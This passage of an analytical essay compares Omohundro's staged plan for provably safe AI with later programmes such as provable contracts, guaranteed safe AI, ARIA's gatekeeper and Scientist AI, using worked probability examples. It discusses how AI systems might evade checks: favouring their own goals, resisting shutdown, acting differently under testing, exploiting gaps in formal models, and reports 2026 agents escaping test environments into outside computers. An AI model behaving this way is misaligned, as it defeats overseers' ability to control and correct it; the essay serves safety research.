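The checker also can't ensure that a system has the intended goal. Suppose $S_2$ has the goal of winning chess games and must design $S_3$. The checker can stop $S_2$ from starting an $S_3$ that breaks the memory limit, but not from designing one that obeys every listed limit and still favours $S_2$'s goal over the one people intended. A proof can rule this out only if the specification describes the intended goal, which brings back the problem of human values.

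If $S_6$ is vastly more capable than $S_5$, a full proof about $S_6$ may also be too long for $S_5$ to check. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover by questioning it.

A common illustration involves two balls that look identical to the verifier. The prover claims that they have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, secretly swaps them or leaves them in place, and asks the prover which it did. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, so it has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is

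$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}\approx\text{one in a million}$$

Carlson suggests representing the rules of an AI system's behaviour controls as prime numbers, so that a verifier can use number theory to test whether behaviour is "safe". He thinks such methods could reduce the hazards between one generation of AI and the next to an acceptably low level. They would help a weaker verifier check a more powerful system, but the verifier can test only the claim it is given, so someone still has to express "safe" in a form it can test.

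### How errors accumulate

In a 2015 interview with Faggella (2015), in *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*, Omohundro described a sequence in which "at every stage we have a very high confidence of safety". High confidence in each stage isn't the same as high confidence in the sequence. If each of $n$ stages is safe with probability $p$, given that the earlier ones were, then the probability that they are all safe is $p^n$:

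| Number of stages | 99% safe at each stage | 99.9% safe at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If each of ten stages is 99% safe, the chance of at least one failure is almost 10%. If a failure means losing control of a powerful system, that is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's hope in 2013 of avoiding "significant risk along the development path". For all ten stages together to be 99% safe, each has to be about 99.9% safe.

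Later stages can also repair earlier ones. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, but its successor finds 90% of such flaws before they do any harm. The remaining risk is 0.1% per stage, which brings a ten-stage sequence's chance of avoiding harm back to about 99%. This is a good reason to work in stages, as long as the early systems are too weak for a flaw to be disastrous.

A flaw shared by every stage affects the total risk differently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the original specification leaves out rented servers, and every system uses that specification. The simple calculation would include a new 1% risk at each stage, but there is only a single 1% risk for the whole sequence, so the total is lower than calculated. However, no successor will find the flaw, because each one checks against the same faulty specification. The shared flaw therefore adds as much risk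 as all ten separate flaws combined after correction.

The flaw may also do no harm until late in the sequence. $S_1$ has no network connection, so it can't rent a server. If $S_6$ is the first system with money and internet access, the first five stages will succeed without revealing the flaw, and the failure will occur in a much more powerful system. Keeping the early systems weak doesn't protect people from this kind of flaw.

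A shared mistake in estimating safety is worse still. Suppose the developers believe that each stage is 99% safe, but there is a 10% chance that their method of estimation is wrong and the true figure is 80%. The chance that all ten stages are safe becomes

$$0.9\times0.99^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}\approx0.82$$

This is about eight percentage points below the original estimate, and nearly all of the difference comes from one possible error. Developers could reduce the danger by having separate teams write specifications and formal models for different stages, but they would lose some of the efficiency of letting each system build directly on the last.

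### Settling values and laws in time

The strategy can begin without a complete theory of human values, which is an advantage over proposals that need the right utility function before anyone switches on a powerful AI. In 2012, Omohundro wrote that people could build the first systems without resolving every question, then use simulation and reasoning tools to study the rest "slowly and with careful forethought". Limits on hardware and energy would protect people in the meantime.

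Omohundro suggested topics for the early systems to study. Small societies discourage selfishness partly through reputation, because people known to be selfish can't find partners for work or trade. $S_1$ could use simulations to test whether something similar would work among AI systems. Positive psychology, the study of human strengths and happiness, could help show what people value, though he noted that the field had formally existed only since 1998 and needed much more research.

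A system needs values more as its developers loosen the limits on it. A system that can only design chips needs little understanding of fairness, while one that runs a city's transport has to weigh the interests of different people. Before relaxing a limit, the developers should therefore settle the questions about values that the limit had made unimportant.

It is hard to tell whether a utility function is right. Suppose $S_1$ proposes one for the powerful $S_3$, and a panel agrees with its ranking in 990 of 1,000 test cases. The panel may have misjudged some cases, and $S_3$ would seek out extreme outcomes that weren't in the test. A formal proof could show that $S_3$ maximises the function, but not that the function is right. If $S_1$ also argues for its proposal, the panel may agree because the argument is persuasive.

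The developers might also run out of time. A technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) considers what to do if AI reaches rapid, open-ended self-improvement before anyone has fully solved the problems in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It assumes that the content and mechanisms of the emerging systems are effectively opaque, and argues that interim strategies could then be crucial. Scaffolding would be hard to start at that point because Omohundro's proofs require an accurate model of the system.

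### Keeping ahead of unrestricted systems

The strategy also has to work before somebody builds a dangerous system without it. Omohundro knew that developers had incentives to move quickly. His 2014 slides cite a McKinsey estimate of a $50 trillion opportunity by 2025, and a US Air Force report on the advantage autonomous systems could have over adversaries who rely on human decision speeds. A developer who stops to prove each stage safe would get these benefits later than one who doesn't.

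With invented numbers, suppose the scaffolding strategy takes 20 years, and five other projects each have a 3% chance per year of building a dangerous unrestricted system. The chance that none of them does so is

$$0.97^{5\times20}\approx5\%$$

If the strategy took only five years, the chance would be about 47%. In this example, shortening the strategy matters much more than improving the safety of each stage from 99% to 99.9%.

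Omohundro's roadmap shortens the dangerous period by making the immune system one of the first things $S_1$ designs. If that system could stop harmful AI early, the developers would have to stay ahead only until it was working, and could take longer over the rest of the work. Once it was designed, governments would still have to agree to deploy it, and the safe systems running it would have to overcome the resource disadvantage that their safety checks impose.

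International agreements could also provide more time, though Omohundro expected AI to be harder to manage and verify than nuclear weapons. He told Faggella that writing an advanced AI system takes only a PC and a basement. This exaggerates how easy it is to build the most capable models, which companies train in large data centres that inspectors could find. It better describes what happens after someone copies a finished model. Omohundro made a similar point about "script kiddies", people who use hacking tools they couldn't have written.

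### Oracle AI and the AI Nanny

Other writers proposed different first steps. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. People could ask it how to cure a disease or build a safer AI, then decide what to do with the answer. The three researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

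$S_1$ could be a kind of oracle, since it would mainly produce designs. An oracle is limited to answering questions but may have enormous computing power, while Omohundro also wanted to limit $S_1$'s resources and running time. An oracle's answers can cause harm if people act on them, and a design for $S_2$ could fill thousands of pages, which leaves far more room for manipulation than a yes-or-no answer. Requiring a proof with the design would help, because people could reject the design without judging whether the oracle's explanation was honest.

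In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) listed oracle AI, regulation and confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they favoured value learning and human-like architectures. Omohundro's strategy similarly puts restrictions first and systems with good values later. However, an oracle doesn't stop other developers, and an owner who asks it for a profitable plan may then build a system to carry the plan out.

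In "AI Nanny", also from 2012, Ben Goertzel responded to the race by asking whether humanity should build a global AI system to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies, avoid rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and hand over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years.

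If the Nanny worked, it would give people far more time than Omohundro's early systems could. But it reverses his order of development, because it needs great power before anyone has finished studying values and laws. The drive to protect its goal could make it hand over control if that is part of the goal, but the same drive could make it refuse if the designers describe the handover badly. By then, nobody else would be strong enough to overrule it.

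The two plans are more alike than they first appear, because Omohundro's global immune system would need much of the Nanny's surveillance and force to stop every project that might build an unrestricted system. $S_1$ could stay on one computer while it designed the immune system, but whatever operated the immune system would have to reach beyond one computer.

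## How later provable-safety programmes compare

Several research programmes since 2014 have aimed to prove limits on AI systems, as Omohundro had proposed. Some build directly on his work, while others reached similar ideas from software verification or machine learning.

### Verification in the 2015 research priorities

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) included verification among the problems they wanted AI researchers to study. Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting their list. Daniel Dewey had proposed the value learner in 2011.

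They described a proof about an agent as having the form

$$\varphi\rightarrow\psi$$

where $\varphi$ is an assumption about the agent's surroundings and $\psi$ is a requirement on its behaviour. An agent with a correct proof can still do harm, either because $\varphi$ is false or because $\psi$ isn't what people wanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be perfectly correct. The designer should have asked for a clean floor, but no proof can reveal this, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with.

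Russell and colleagues also explained why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software. A programmer usually knows what machine a program will run on, but a robot's designer only partly knows the surroundings it will work in. One option is to prove that the robot acts correctly given what it believes, such as that a chess robot never moves its arm when it believes a hand is in the way. The designer then doesn't have to model hands, but a robot with a broken camera could hit someone without violating the requirement.

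All this resembles Omohundro's warning that theorems are only as good as their models, but the citations suggest a different origin. Russell and colleagues took the problem partly from Omohundro, citing his 2007 paper for the claim that AI systems will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. They apparently did not take his remedy, since for verification they cite a US military project on secure software, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on self-modifying agents, and the seL4 kernel.

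### Hardware that checks proofs

Omohundro and Tegmark's *Provably safe systems* (2023) comes directly from Omohundro's plan. They trace their approach to his 2013 paper and to a later talk by each of them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main addition is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want to build this check into hardware, so that a chip won't run anything without a valid proof. For example, if the chess robot writes a faster algorithm and proves that the algorithm never uses more than 1,000 blocks of memory or contacts another computer, the chip runs it. The chip won't run a program for breaking into a bank, because the robot can't prove that the program stays off the network.

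Omohundro's early limits on hardware, resources and running time reappear as features of such chips. "Mortal" AI stops working after an expiry date, and "geofenced" AI works only in certain places. "Throttled" AI needs a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea credited to Anthony Aguirre. If a chip needs a new token every hour and each token expires after an hour, a regulator can stop the system within an hour by issuing no more. The expiry also keeps the system from saving up tokens to use when someone tries to shut it down.

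Tegmark and Omohundro would put similar checks, which they call "provable contracts", in drones, laboratories and factories. People could change a contract only under rules that are themselves provable, such as a voting procedure. Unlike the laws in Omohundro's earlier plan, a provable contract is an internal constraint that prevents the machine from carrying out a forbidden action, however much it would gain. The contract therefore doesn't need enforcers stronger than the lawbreaker, although somebody still has to make every manufacturer install it.

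In one of their examples, terrorists want to design a virus, make it and spread it with drones. The AI that designs molecules, the data centre that runs it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would all require proofs of safety. If each of the four checks independently missed one dangerous plan in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through. But if all four relied on the same faulty definition of a dangerous virus, they would miss the same plans, and one in ten would get through.

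The paper differs from Omohundro's earlier work in how it treats learned systems. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks such as language models look too messy to verify. People would instead use a network to discover a good algorithm, then have other AI translate it into ordinary code. In *Provably safe AI*, Tegmark gives the small example of a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool analysed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly.

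The translation and the proof were possible because addition has a short, exact rule. Face recognition may not have one, and if the shortest accurate program for it is as complicated as the network, translating the network won't make it easier to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their paper. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

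This is reasonable as a claim about a mathematical description of a computer, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can find the proof, which might be too long to store. It also doesn't cover violations through features that the description leaves out, such as the shared instruction cache that Omohundro discussed in 2013. The theorem shows that unproven systems might have flaws, but it doesn't rule out flaws in proven ones.

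### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that use three components to give a quantitative guarantee of safety. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

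Suppose that the chess robot moves real pieces with a mechanical arm, and its designer wants to protect the opponent's hand. The specification is that the moving arm may touch the hand in at most one game in 10,000. The world model contains these assumptions:

- The opponent's hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction.
- The arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.1 seconds to stop.
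- A sensor measures the distance between them every 0.05 seconds.
- The sensor fails in at most one game in 100,000.

The arm starts to brake as soon as the sensor finds the hand within 40 centimetres. In the worst case, the hand comes within that distance just after a measurement, so 0.05 seconds pass before the next one, and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop. In that time the hand and arm can approach each other by at most

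$$(2+0.5)\times(0.05+0.1)=0.375\text{ metres}$$

This leaves a gap of 2.5 centimetres. The verifier has therefore proved that the moving arm can touch the hand only if the sensor fails, which happens in at most one game in 100,000. The specification allows one accident in 10,000 games, so the robot passes.

The proof doesn't depend on the robot's goals or how it chooses its chess moves. It covers every movement the opponent could make up to the maximum speed, so there is no need to predict what the opponent will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and easy to understand.

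The guarantee can still fail in the two ways that Russell and colleagues described. The assumption about hands would be false if an opponent lunged at 3 metres per second, which could close a gap of 52.5 centimetres before the arm stops. The arm could also knock over a cup of hot tea, which the specification doesn't mention.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate each component on a scale. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete description of everything people might want in every situation. A handwritten rule about one arm is at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered. The proof about the arm would be at level 9 or 10, because the true chance of an accident can't exceed the calculated one as long as the world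 model is right.

### Why tests may not be enough

Tests can also provide numerical estimates of safety. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without an accident, its accident rate is probably below one in a million miles, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. But if accidents occur independently, a car that averages one every million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The estimate also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

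An AI system might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A proof avoids this problem if it covers every input, including inputs outside tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want to the history of bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

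The comparison with bridge engineering is encouraging, but it supports a weaker guarantee than proof about every possible event, because engineers calculate a bridge's loads with approximate models, add a margin for error and inspect the bridge afterwards. The comparison is also limited because a capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for mistakes in its engineers' calculations.

### Descent and convergence

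Omohundro co-wrote the 2024 paper with 16 others, including Russell and Tegmark. But the only work of his on its list of central examples is the 2023 paper, which appears alongside six other proposals from people who had studied theorem proving, trustworthy software and machine learning. Dalrymple, Tegmark, Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio report that they recognised how similar their plans were at the UK's Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023. This is better evidence that the plans converged than that they came from a single source.

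The paper doesn't claim that its three-part design is new either. It describes the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate components for modelling, specification and verification. It also acknowledges Eric Drexler for his "open agency model", which separates specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution.

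Dalrymple and colleagues treat some of the earlier remedies for AI drives as possible specifications. They cite Armstrong's work on oracle AI and indifference for cautious conditions that aim to be sufficient for safety, and *Corrigibility* for properties that would make a system safer without ensuring safe behaviour. The original proposals mostly tried to produce safe behaviour through the AI's utility function, whereas a verifier can check a system against a specification regardless of the system's goals.

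The framework also requires a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the probability of hitting a hand falls below a fixed threshold, the robot has met the specification, and reducing the probability further gains nothing in safety terms. Like Armstrong's satisficer, a system with such a threshold avoids the endless recounting of Bostrom's paperclip agent, but here a verifier also checks each plan independently. The verifier could reject a satisficer's plan to build a dangerous maximiser, provided that the specification covered what the new machine would do.

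### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Dalrymple wrote the plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. ARIA divided the work into three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; AI systems that can use these tools; and trials in practical settings such as electricity grids. ARIA aims to build a "gatekeeper" that checks the actions a more capable AI proposes and allows only those with adequate guarantees.

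The gatekeeper design resembles Omohundro's hybrid design, in which a planner searches freely and provably safe actions serve as a fallback. The two differ mainly in what they must model. Omohundro's early proofs concerned what a program did inside its computer, while a gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs a model of power stations, demand and weather.

A power grid is a fairly good place to start, since engineers already have mathematical models of it and can say exactly what they want to avoid, such as an overloaded line. Success with a grid would be weaker evidence that a gatekeeper could judge a business plan or a political speech.

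Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in 2025 to develop "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the underlying idea from his work in 2024. The system considers many possible theories $T$ and gives each a probability based on the data $D$. It can then estimate the chance that an action $a$ will cause harm:

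$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability of being true and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and predicts a 20% chance. The weighted average chance of harm is about 2.1%. A more cautious system might block the action anyway, because a plausible theory predicts serious danger.

The formula is structured much like Dewey's value learner, which averaged over possible utility functions. Dewey's system was uncertain about what people want and chose its own actions, while Bengio's is uncertain about how the world works and only makes predictions. Hibbard also wanted a system to start by only observing the world.

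A system without goals has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, so Scientist AI would avoid these drives instead of restraining them. But training a system to predict doesn't prove that it has no goals. If people use the predictor to screen an ordinary agent's actions, the agent still has a reason to look for harmful actions that the predictor rates as safe.

The guarantee is also weaker than in the example of the arm. Exact calculations over all theories take far too much computing, so a neural network has to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with a larger network or longer training, but eventual accuracy wouldn't show how wrong the current estimate is. And if none of the theories considered includes a particular danger, changing their probabilities won't reveal it.

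### What changed from the earlier plan

| | Omohundro's plan, 2011–2014 | *Provably safe systems* | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Hardware, resources, shutdown and self-improvement | Any rule that people can state formally | Harmful effects on the world, often as a probability |
| Model | The computer first, its surroundings later | Software and hardware, including attempts to tamper with them | Whatever surroundings affect the specification |
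| Who finds the proof | People, then each AI system for the next | Mostly AI systems | People or AI systems |
| Limits on the system | Strict at first, looser at each stage | Hardware blocks any program without a proof | Only outputs that pass the verifier take effect |
| Role of the system's goals | They should favour staying within the limits | The proof should hold whatever they are | The verifier should work whatever they are |

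The last row shows the largest change in principle. In 2013, Omohundro warned against limits that a system is motivated to violate, and wanted to combine proof with a suitable utility function. Ten years later, he and Tegmark were designing for hostile AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their framework doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI at its core, which makes it suitable for neural networks whose goals nobody can read. But the proof then can't rely on the system's goals, and the system can exploit any mistake in the model.

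The newer programmes also rely less on a sequence of increasingly powerful systems, though they keep part of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that only works with a theorem prover and adds to a library of mathematical facts. It would know little about the outside world and so have few opportunities to seek power, but it could do much of the work of verifying more capable systems. It resembles $S_1$, the first system in Omohundro's roadmap, but unlike $S_1$ it wouldn't also design laws and human values.

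Time limits and fallbacks also reappear in the later proposals. A guaranteed safe system might run for a fixed period and then stop unless it passes verification again. While it runs, a monitor would compare events with the world model and switch to a backup if they disagreed. For the chess robot, a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second would contradict the world model, and the arm could fold away before anyone reached towards it again.

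The newer approach may also be cheaper to repeat. Extensive testing costs money for every new system, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect good specifications and verification tools to be reusable across many systems. This could reduce the disadvantage that safety checks impose on careful developers, a concern Omohundro raised in 2013. The saving would be smaller for a system that enters new surroundings, because it would need a new world model.

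### Can the models be good enough?

Engineers used formal methods on the landing system of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, searching every possible state of part of its computer design for errors. Their result covered the design's logic, but not whether the parachute would open or a faulty transistor would stop the computer from working. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

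Sceptics of provable safety consider this typical. Engineers have proved many things about programs and chips, but they have only estimates of how safe drones and self-driving cars are. A proof that a drone will never crash or that a self-driving car will never hit anyone would be extremely valuable, but engineers have neither.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept the point, since all their guarantees hold relative to a world model. They answer that any safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least states those beliefs openly. It can also include its own chance of being wrong. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

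$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million and the system takes one step per second. The guarantee is about 99.9% for the first 17 minutes and about 35% for the first 12 days, which supports Omohundro's preference for limited running times. But the guarantee depends on the value of $\epsilon$, which nobody can prove from inside the model. Developers would have to estimate it from experience, and an AI system looking for the model's mistakes could make that experience misleading.

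### Biology, people and missing information

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would screen DNA orders and reject any that could help produce something dangerous. Perfect screening would require knowing how any sequence might affect a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease may take years to develop.

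Information about the starting conditions is also scarce. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about the cells it enters. They propose inferring those facts from data and making cautious assumptions where the data are insufficient.

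These figures are a strong objection to simulating people atom by atom, but many guarantees don't require such detail. The proof about the chess robot's arm treated the opponent as a hand with a maximum speed. A DNA machine could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, which is the kind of limited property that *Provably safe systems* recommends starting with.

This makes the guarantee weaker. A list of known pathogens leaves out new viruses, just as the penalties for approaching cash machines did not cover robbery from 11 feet away. The machine could make only sequences that experts have already approved. That would exclude unknown viruses, but scientists would have to wait for approval of useful new sequences. A cautious model can replace an accurate one if people accept that the system will do less than it could.

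Such a cautious rule is much harder to find for a chatbot. The same answer might be harmless to one reader and help another commit a crime, and true statements can mislead in the wrong context. A rule strict enough to exclude every harmful use would also exclude nearly every useful answer.

Even a definition of harm requires judgements that people may dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the chess robot's owner usually receives $100 a week in prize money, but one week the robot enters no tournaments. The robot has harmed him if the default is $100, but has only failed to help him if the default is no income. Both calculations can be correct, and verification can't establish which default is fair.

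### Designing machines that people can verify

Omohundro accepts many of the practical difficulties but concludes that engineers don't need a method that can verify every possible machine, because they can choose designs that are easy to verify. For example, the speed limit on the chess robot's arm makes the proof possible. By the same calculation, an arm that could move at 20 metres per second would have to stop whenever a hand was within 3.3 metres, so the robot could hardly play.

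He also argues that the basic laws of physics are well enough known for everyday conditions, which is true as far as experiments show. This answers Goertzel's worry, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also suspected that the only agents anyone could prove safe in advance would need an impossible amount of computing, which is a more serious problem. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a room doesn't make it practical to calculate what the people in it will do.

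Discussing these objections, Omohundro has described his aim more narrowly as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and control over the computing power available to AI. He doesn't claim to be able to prove that something like a human brain will always act safely. This narrower aim is easier to defend than the title of the 2023 paper, but it is a smaller remedy. An AI system might still do harm by persuading people or by using machines outside the protected infrastructure.

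The buyer of a physical machine also has to know that it matches the design that was proved safe. A manufacturer could prove that a DNA machine is safe and then sell one with an extra circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. An attacker who can't take over such a machine may still be able to disable it by setting off the sensors. Users of a chatbot on a remote server would also need evidence that the server is running the verified program, which requires secure hardware, inspections or both.

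Attackers have already used physical effects against verified systems. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly reading one part of a computer's memory can change bits stored nearby. Omohundro warned of this type of attack in 2013.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said he likes formal verification and wants it in a varied set of safety methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining several methods, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. It is mainly about how much protection proof can add outside the computer, and how soon.

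### Proofs that AI systems find

The feasibility of these programmes depends partly on whether AI can make proofs much easier to produce. The seL4 team needed about 27 lines of proof for every line of verified code, so people couldn't write proofs by hand for all the world's software.

Early results in automated theorem proving were promising. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test based on MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics. Two years later, a system from Meta proved 82.6%. *Provably safe systems* gives a reason to expect further gains from splitting proofs into parts. Suppose a proof consists of 20 choices between two options. A full search covers $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. If an AI system finds a useful halfway point, it can search for two proofs of ten choices each, which takes only $2^{10}+2^{10}=2{,}048$ combinations.

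A small, trusted checker must still verify the proofs that AI systems find. MetaMath's checker is only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

AI has become much better at mathematics since 2022, which strengthens this part of the case. But writing a correct specification is often harder than writing the code. For example, an AI system could prove that a program sorts a list into the right order even though the program deletes half the entries, because the specification didn't require it to keep them all. AI can suggest such requirements, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose having it look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. People would then decide which specification they meant.

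Large systems are also harder to prove correct. In 2023, chip engineers reported that a computer took 7.5 hours to prove that a design for dividing numbers was correct, after they had split the problem into smaller ones. Engineers still rely heavily on simulation and random tests to check whole chips. Even when a divider has been proven correct, the parts around it can send it the wrong numbers.

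### Safety cases and the failures of 2026

A guarantee could also become a condition for using a system. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would have to show that the risk is acceptable, rather than regulators having to show that it isn't. Tegmark goes further in *Provably safe AI* and says that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are.

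A safety case can include evidence other than formal proof. For the chess robot, it might combine the calculation about braking distance with tests of the sensor and records of how fast opponents move their hands. This seems the most practical use of formal methods for now, because engineers can prove claims about the parts they can model well and must state their evidence for the rest.

In 2026, AI agents escaped the test environments of leading developers and broke into outside computers. Those environments used ordinary barriers that nobody had proved secure, so the escapes aren't evidence against proven limits. They do support Omohundro's prediction that a capable system will treat a barrier as a problem to solve, and they strengthen the case for better barriers. A fair test of his remedy would give a similarly capable system a strong reason to break a proven limit on real hardware, and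 see whether it found something that the formal model used in the proof had left out.
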